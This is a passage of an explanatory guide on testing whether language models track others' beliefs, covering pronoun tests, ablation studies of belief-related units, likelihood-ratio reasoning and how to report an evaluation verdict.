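| Fails | Passes | Passes | Doesn't work out Tom's beliefs, or doesn't use them without a reminder |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Works out Tom's beliefs and acts on them, at least in stories like these |

A model may pass both of the easier versions but fail when it has to infer Tom's beliefs. If it answers the separate belief questions correctly, it has the information but isn't using it. Telling it to consider what the recipient already knows before sending a message may be enough to fix that. If it answers the questions wrongly, that instruction is unlikely to help, and someone should check its messages before they reach Tom.

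## Checking whether language and belief tracking share machinery inside the model

Two models could give the same answers in every test so far but reach them in different ways. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test directly whether its handling of pronouns depends on the parts it uses to track beliefs. They find the parts the model uses to answer belief questions, disable them, and see whether the model still handles "I" and "you" correctly. If it does, that ability doesn't depend on the disabled parts.

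A language model consists of many simple units, each of which produces a number as the model reads text. Researchers can replace any of these numbers while the model is running, which lets them test whether language and belief tracking rely on the same units. Psychologists can't do this with a three-year-old, so they had to look for children who develop one ability before the other.

### Language and theory of mind in the human brain

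*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) divides language ability into two kinds. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with a plural noun. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, tracking a situation and understanding other people.

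This division is based on findings about the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It does not respond when they do arithmetic or reason about other people's mental states.

Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage such as a stroke, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and cope with complex social situations. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with a severe loss of grammar who still passed theory-of-mind tests. Deaf children who learn to sign late have trouble understanding false beliefs, so language may matter more for learning to understand beliefs than for using that understanding afterwards.

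The aphasia cases show that people can reason about beliefs without grammar, but our question is whether a speaker can use "I" and "you" without reasoning about beliefs. The brain scans are more relevant, but we can't tell from them whether these words belong with grammar or with social reasoning. The rule for "you" is formal knowledge, but working out who is speaking to whom is functional, because it is part of keeping track of a situation. A model could therefore keep grammar and social reasoning separate and still use some of the same units for "you" and for beliefs.

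### Grammar and social reasoning in language models

Models do seem to keep grammar and social reasoning largely apart. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 46 tasks of four kinds. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "the keys" requires "are" and "the key" requires "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron (one type of unit) contributed to a task:

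importance = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would shift if the neuron's activity changed slightly. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the two problems and influences the answer.

They then took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task and disabled them during another by giving each neuron the activity it would have had on the altered version of the second task. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

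| Neurons disabled | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling the social-reasoning neurons did little harm to any kind of task, including social reasoning. The social-reasoning tasks ranged from emotions and beliefs to social norms, and models may not use the same neurons for all of them. The language tasks covered only grammar and word meaning. The closest to perspective-shifting language was matching "herself" to "Katherine", which doesn't depend on who is speaking.

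Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a less clear division between formal and functional tasks in five smaller models. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do most of the task by itself. The median overlap was only slightly higher between circuits for two formal tasks (15 per cent) than between circuits for a formal and a functional task (11 per cent). However, a circuit for one formal task usually worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. They left out social reasoning because language models were generally poor at it.

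### The study of theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning

Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (February 2026) asked whether models use the same units for this as for theory of mind, a possibility they call functional integration.

Across 48 models, theory-of-mind scores and pragmatic scores had a correlation of 0.68. This could be because more capable models do better on both tests, although theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than general language scores did.

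The researchers then disabled units in 20 of the models. They located these units by adapting a method from brain imaging that compares activity during two kinds of story. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a printed bus timetable still shows an old departure time. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a person who believes it.

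The researchers compared each unit's activity just before the model answered across the two kinds of story. They selected units whose activity differed significantly, up to 1 per cent of all units, and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity differed least. They repeated this with eight selections of units, based on stories about beliefs and desires, irony and deception, economic games, and moral decisions.

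The table gives the average results for all 20 models and all eight selections, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets.

| Test | Fall from the intact model | Extra fall compared with disabling control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatic reasoning | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| General language | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Not reported |

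These figures are differences in a regression model, not percentage points. If they are on the log-odds scale that such regressions normally use, disabling the control units would lower a model's theory-of-mind score from 70 per cent to about 66 per cent, and disabling the theory-of-mind units would lower it to between 64 and 65 per cent. So disabling the control units lowered performance about three-quarters as much as disabling the theory-of-mind units.

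Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the results are suggestive evidence for functional integration, and that models may have connected "social world models" rather than separate skills. "Suggestive" seems right, because disabling the selected units clearly did more damage than disabling controls for only three of the eight selections. The units selected with economic games had the largest effect, but disabling them also harmed general language. Stories about irony and deception are the closest to pragmatic reasoning, yet disabling the units selected with them harmed pragmatic reasoning no more than disabling control units did.

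The study also can't show that general language performance was unaffected, because the interval for its fall extends to 0.35, more than the average fall in theory-of-mind performance.

An earlier study with a similar method, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models on belief questions and found no special theory-of-mind units. Disabling units selected with belief stories did not lower the models' scores significantly more than disabling random units. Disabling units selected with arithmetic problems lowered the scores more than disabling those selected with belief stories. The 2025 study used only ten stories of each kind, compared with 100 in the 2026 study, which may explain some of the difference in results.

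Both studies set units to zero, which Hanna and colleagues warn against. Zero may be far outside a unit's normal range, so the change can damage the model regardless of what the unit normally does. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using activity from another version of the same task instead.

One of the pragmatic tests in the 2026 study involved deictic words. The models read a dialogue and had to work out from expressions such as "here" whether an object was in a certain place. Eighteen of the 20 models took this test with units disabled. But the researchers report the pragmatic test results together, so we can't tell whether scores on this one fell.

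### What the shared units may be doing

Even if a model uses the same units for belief questions and pronouns, those units may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 13 of the models a task about which box contains which object. The task doesn't involve beliefs, yet for most selections of units, performance fell most on this task. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning may both rely on keeping track of people and things.

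*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model might track what characters believe. In the paper's stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla might fill a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it being filled.

One study found that Llama-3-70B labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. In a story about Bob and Carla, it stores the labels for Bob and his bottle together with the label for his drink. When a question mentions Carla and her cup, the model matches their labels to identify the answer as the second drink, then retrieves what that drink is.

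An experiment with pairs of stories supports this account. One story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the other, the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the model's activity just before its answer from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it from a late stage of processing, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from a middle stage, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The middle-stage activity evidently represented "the first drink" rather than "tea", and the model then looked up the first drink in the coffee story.

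If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model takes another step, connecting Bob with Carla's actions. This step most resembles theory of mind, because it makes the answer depend on what someone could see. But the story states who can see whom, and a character who missed something is ignorant rather than mistaken, so a general procedure for looking up linked facts might be enough to answer correctly.

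The same procedure would help interpret a quoted "you" in the puppet task, because the model has to retrieve from earlier in the story which puppet Pig was talking to. Disabling the units that link people to events could therefore impair both pronoun interpretation and belief tracking.

Shared units could also serve a more basic function, such as tracking word positions. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered about 0.001 per cent of models' parameters, selecting ones that strongly affected belief tasks. The average belief score of one Llama model fell from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent. But altered models also became worse at repeating a passage and answering general exam questions, because the parameters affected how the models kept track of word positions. The researchers had excluded parameters that were important for language in general, but this did not prevent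 the wider damage.

### A disabling test for deictic words

None of these studies reports how disabling the units a model uses for beliefs affects "I", "you", "here" or "this" separately. Researchers could adapt Han and colleagues' method to test this.

The evaluator needs an open-weight model that does well on both the pronoun items and the belief stories. To find the model's belief neurons, the evaluator can use pairs of stories about Tom's keys that differ only in whether Tom saw his flatmate move them. Both versions should be equally long and contain no deictic words. The evaluator then disables the top 0.1 per cent of neurons and gives the model new items of five kinds.

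- Belief questions, including true-belief controls
- Deictic words, including the written puppet task with direct and indirect reports
- Questions about who spoke to whom, with no deictic words or beliefs
- Questions about an old photograph that shows the keys where they used to be
- Ordinary grammar

To disable the neurons, the evaluator should replace their activity on each item with their activity on a matched item that has a different answer. In the puppet task, the matched item could be the same report with Frog's and Dog's roles swapped. The evaluator should also disable the same number of random neurons from the same layers, in several separate runs, to measure how much damage disabling that many neurons would do regardless of which ones are chosen.

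The true-belief controls matter here too. When Wu and colleagues altered one Llama model, its score on one type of false-belief story rose from 87.5 to 96 per cent, but its score on matched stories in which someone had told the character the truth fell from 89.5 to 66.5 per cent. The altered model was evidently attributing false beliefs more readily.

The next table shows how to interpret the main outcomes if grammar is unharmed and the random neurons make little difference.

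| Beliefs | Deictic words | Who spoke to whom, and photographs | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Deictic words don't depend on these belief neurons |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Both rely on keeping track of people, things or situations |
| Worse | Worse | Unchanged | Both rely on something more specific, possibly to do with minds |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The test found the wrong neurons, or the model can manage without them |

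In the first outcome, the model would be like a three-year-old who says "you" correctly but fails the test about Maxi's chocolate. The third outcome would be the best evidence that using deictic words correctly depends on belief tracking. It would show that whatever the model does to answer belief questions also helps it with "I" and "you", but not that the model understands minds.

"Unchanged" needs a strict definition. If a model gets 95 per cent of 1,000 independent items right, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a fall of one point could easily go unnoticed. If the items are very easy for the model, it might also lose some of its ability without making more mistakes. The evaluator should therefore also check whether the probability the model assigns to the right answer falls.

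The evaluator should then run the test in reverse, disabling the neurons that matter most for deictic words and asking the belief questions. Suppose this makes the model's answers less accurate, while disabling the belief neurons doesn't affect its use of deictic words. Belief tracking would then depend on some of the machinery for deictic words, but a model could still use the words correctly without tracking beliefs.

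An evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't run this test, though the model's developer could. The disabling studies described here used open-weight models released no later than early 2025, and their results may not hold for the model someone plans to use.

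## Weighing the results and writing the verdict

Suppose a model gets every pronoun item right, does well on the belief questions and fails most of the action tests. The evaluator has to decide what to say about the model's social understanding. Borrowing from research on children would be convenient. If children who use pronouns well also tend to understand other people, a model's pronoun scores might be evidence of its social understanding.

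### From children to language models

Language and social skill are correlated in children, but they need not be in a model, which learns from text without the social interaction children have. In children, the two develop together and seem to help each other. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* describes evidence that the influence runs in both directions, though more strongly from language to theory of mind.

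Hu and colleagues suggest checking which abilities occur together in models and comparing the pattern with people's. If the patterns differ, models and people probably acquire the abilities in different ways or use different information.

There is some evidence that abilities are related differently in models than in people. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in *CogBattery*. Across the models, accuracy at repeating digits correlated at 0.44 with accuracy at naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. In people, the correlation was 0.06. The models' scores also tended to rise with size, and the main dimension the scores shared correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. So if pronoun scores and belief scores are correlated across models, this may only mean that bigger models are better at most things.

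In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested OLMo 2 models at many points during training. As one would expect, the 13-billion-parameter model learned to say where an object was before it learned to say where someone would look for it. But it did better than chance on the belief stories only after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. It also never learned to say reliably who had first put the object down, although it tracked that character's beliefs best. It would be very unusual for a child to know where someone thinks an object is but not that the same person put it there.

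Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier than it learned to answer belief questions, so for a long stretch of training it had good grammar but no measurable grasp of false belief.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the general problem using a concept called measurement invariance. A test has this property if

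F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the score, ξ is the trait that the test is supposed to measure, y is a particular level of that trait, g is the group the test-taker belongs to, and F gives the probabilities of the possible scores. In other words, two test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they come from. A pronoun test would need to be equally hard for a child and a model that both lack an understanding of belief. It probably isn't, because the model has read vastly more dialogue.

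They conclude that researchers should stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in AI. This is a good reason not to say that a model has the theory of mind of a six-year-old, but a weaker reason to give up false-belief stories, since evaluators can use controls to find out what a model's answers depend on.

Evaluators also have to state whether their verdict is about matching human behaviour or matching the computation behind it. Hu and colleagues show how a system can do the first without the second by imagining a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing answer, so its score keeps rising although it never learns to multiply. A claim about computation therefore needs evidence from inside the model as well as good scores.

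### Whether this is a double standard

One might object that tests of people are indirect too, since nobody can observe a child's theory of mind, and that the results of different tests often disagree. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of only 0.089, across 27 samples, between a test that uses short stories and one that uses photographs of eyes. If we credit people with theory of mind on such evidence, it seems unfair to require stronger evidence for a model.

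Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways to judge models unfairly. One is to treat every failure as proof that the model lacks an ability. In one study, people outperformed models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better. The other is to dismiss a success because the model achieved it differently from a person. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method.

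*Understanding Large Language Models* adds that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

People and models should get the same instructions and practice, and a claim about behaviour shouldn't depend on whether the model works like a brain. But we still can't infer social understanding from correct pronouns, because we don't accept that inference for children either. No psychologist would take a three-year-old's correct pronouns as proof that she understands false belief.

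A fair way to judge both a child and a model is to consider how likely each would be to pass the test without the ability. That likelihood can differ between them.

### How far one result should move the estimate

The likelihood ratio puts that question into numbers. It is the probability of a result if the model has social understanding, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. To update an estimate, the evaluator multiplies the odds by this ratio:

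odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 0.30 probability that a model has social understanding, here meaning that it takes account of what others believe when it acts. The table shows how four results would change that estimate. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Result | Probability with social understanding | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
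|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "I" and "you" correctly | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.304 |
| Fails to use them correctly | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| Passes an action test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Fails an action test | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For the first row, 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.297 and 0.70 × 0.97 = 0.679. Dividing 0.297 by the total, 0.976, gives 0.304. Correct pronouns have barely changed the estimate from 0.30, because a model would almost certainly use them correctly with or without social understanding. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point with the phrase "evidence lives in the denominator".

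The figure of 0.97 is invented, but there are reasons to think the real one is high. The small pronoun networks and the robot Nico used pronouns correctly without any means of representing a belief.

Incorrect pronouns change the estimate much more, from 0.30 to 0.125, but this drop depends entirely on the difference between 1 and 3 per cent, which nobody can estimate reliably. If the figures were 2 and 3 per cent, the estimate would fall only to 0.22. A failure can also have an unrelated cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

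The new estimate also depends on the starting estimate. After the same successful action test, someone who began at 0.10 would end at 0.31, and someone who began at 0.60 would end at 0.86. They would still disagree about the model, but they could agree that the test had multiplied the odds by four, so it is better to report that ratio than the final probability.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, apply this approach to a different question, whether AI systems are conscious. They give every system a starting probability of one-sixth, which their evidence lowers to 8 per cent for 2024 language models. They warn readers not to treat this as the actual chance that the models are conscious, because it depends so heavily on the starting point. They are more willing to endorse the direction and strength of the evidence, a likelihood ratio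 of about 0.43.

### Why the numbers are hard to set

Doctors can estimate how often a medical test gives a false positive by trying it on people they know are healthy. Evaluators can't do the same with leading AI models, because they don't know which of them, if any, have social understanding.

"Without social understanding" also covers many kinds of model. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) gives the example of a robot that senses its distance from a wall. We may know how probable a sensor reading is at exactly five metres, but not how probable it is if the wall is "far away", because that could mean many distances. Similarly, a model without social understanding may be guessing or may have learned a clever shortcut, and its chance of passing depends heavily on which.

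Suppose that a quarter of the models without social understanding have a shortcut that works 80 per cent of the time, and that the rest never pass. The probability that a model without social understanding passes is then 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, as in the table. If half of them have the shortcut, that probability rises to 0.40 and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2. Passing the action test then raises the estimate from 0.30 to only 0.46.

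The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by writing a short program for each shortcut anyone can think of and giving each program the test. If a program passes, the test needs another control. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* cites two criteria from Quesque and Rossetti for theory of mind tests. The test must require the test-taker to separate someone else's mental state from their own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as keyword matching. Ordinary items with "I" and "you" don't meet the first criterion.

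Some uncertainty will remain, so the evaluator should give a range. If the probability of passing without social understanding is between 0.10 and 0.40, the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 8, and an initial estimate of 0.30 rises to between 0.46 and 0.77.

### Why related tests count for less

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of all the tests together only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the ability, one test's result doesn't help us predict another's. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014) explains that in 1878 the philosopher Charles Peirce called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence", because such quantities add up like weights on a scale.

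Counting 100 correct uses of "I" and "you" as independent results would badly inflate the estimate. The combined ratio would be (0.99 ÷ 0.97)¹⁰⁰, or about 7.7, and the estimate would rise from 0.30 to 0.77, higher than after a successful action test. But a model that has learned the rule for "you" will get nearly all 100 right whether or not it has social understanding, so the later answers add almost no evidence.

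Shiller and colleagues recall Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would be a slightly better check, but still not an independent one.

The same applies to two action tests, each with a ratio of 4. Passing the first raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.63. If the tests are independent, passing the second raises it to 0.87. If the second test only changes the names in the first, and a model always gets the same result on both, the estimate stays at 0.63. Most pairs of tests are somewhere in between. Suppose a model that has passed the first test has a 90 per cent chance of passing the second if it has social understanding, and a 70 per cent chance if it doesn't. The second test then has a ratio of only 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3, and passing both raises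 the estimate to 0.69.

An evaluator with limited time should therefore choose tests with different weaknesses. After the test with Tom's keys, a game in which the model must mislead an opponent would probably add more evidence than repeating the test with Tom's umbrella.

### What each pattern of results permits

Because the numbers are so uncertain, the verdict should rest mainly on which kinds of test the model passed. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) recommends reporting a separate result for each task instead of one overall score. Its nine models ranked differently on two theory-of-mind tasks (correlation −0.19), though nine is too few to show how the tasks are related.

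In the table below, "passes" means that the model did about as well as people on many new items, including the controls.

| Language | Belief questions | Action tests | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Fails | The model follows the rules for perspective-shifting words |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | It can also say what others believe when someone asks, in stories like those in the test |
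| Passes | Passes | Passes | It also uses what others know and believe when it acts, in situations like those in the test |
| Fails | Passes or fails | Passes | It uses what others know and believe when it acts, in situations like those in the test, but makes mistakes with perspective-shifting words |

The last pattern could occur in a robot or a game-playing agent that has little language. Its mistakes with "you" would matter to anyone who talked to it, but its actions would still be evidence of social understanding. If such a system also failed the belief questions, the evaluator should check whether it had understood the questions.

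A failure in the table means only that the evaluator has not shown that the model has the ability, since the model may have failed for another reason, such as bad planning. Evidence from inside the model can support an additional claim about how the model reaches its answers, but it can't make up for a failed action test.

For a model with the second pattern, the verdict might read as follows. The results are invented.

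> We tested this version of the model on 3 December 2026, using stories we had never published. It interpreted "I" and "you" correctly in 98 per cent of items, compared with 97 per cent for adults. It answered all the belief questions correctly in 54 of 60 stories, compared with 56 for adults. In the action test, it chose the right message in both versions of 21 of 60 stories. Adults did so in 55, and guessing would give about 15. We conclude that the model can say what characters in short stories believe about where things are. We have not shown that it uses those beliefs when it acts, so someone should check messages it writes to people who may lack information. We did not count its pronoun score as evidence that it understands beliefs, and we did not study how it reaches its answers.

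### What the report must include

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that a benchmark needs an explicit case for why its tasks measure the ability in question. The evaluator should make that case in the report. For every test, the report should also give the controls, the number of unpublished items, and the details already recommended for the pronoun items.

- The exact model version and the date. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can keep updating a model on the questions it gets wrong. An open-weight model that the evaluator has downloaded won't change in this way.
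- The full prompts and settings, including whether the model could reason before answering. When Hou and colleagues varied how they presented the same 14 belief questions, the number of models that got all of them right ranged from 16 to 34 out of 54.
- How many items were unpublished, and whether the evaluator had already sent them to a company's model.
- The controls and their results, including the true-belief stories and the version of the action test with a courier.
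- Results from people who took the same test, with the instructions and practice they received. People also do worse on stories with altered details such as transparent containers, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that they would get everything right.
- Results for each combination of conditions, including the kinds of error. In the colour-naming task, both people and models did worse when the word conflicted with the colour. But models gave the word itself as their answer 38 per cent of the time, and people only 4 per cent.
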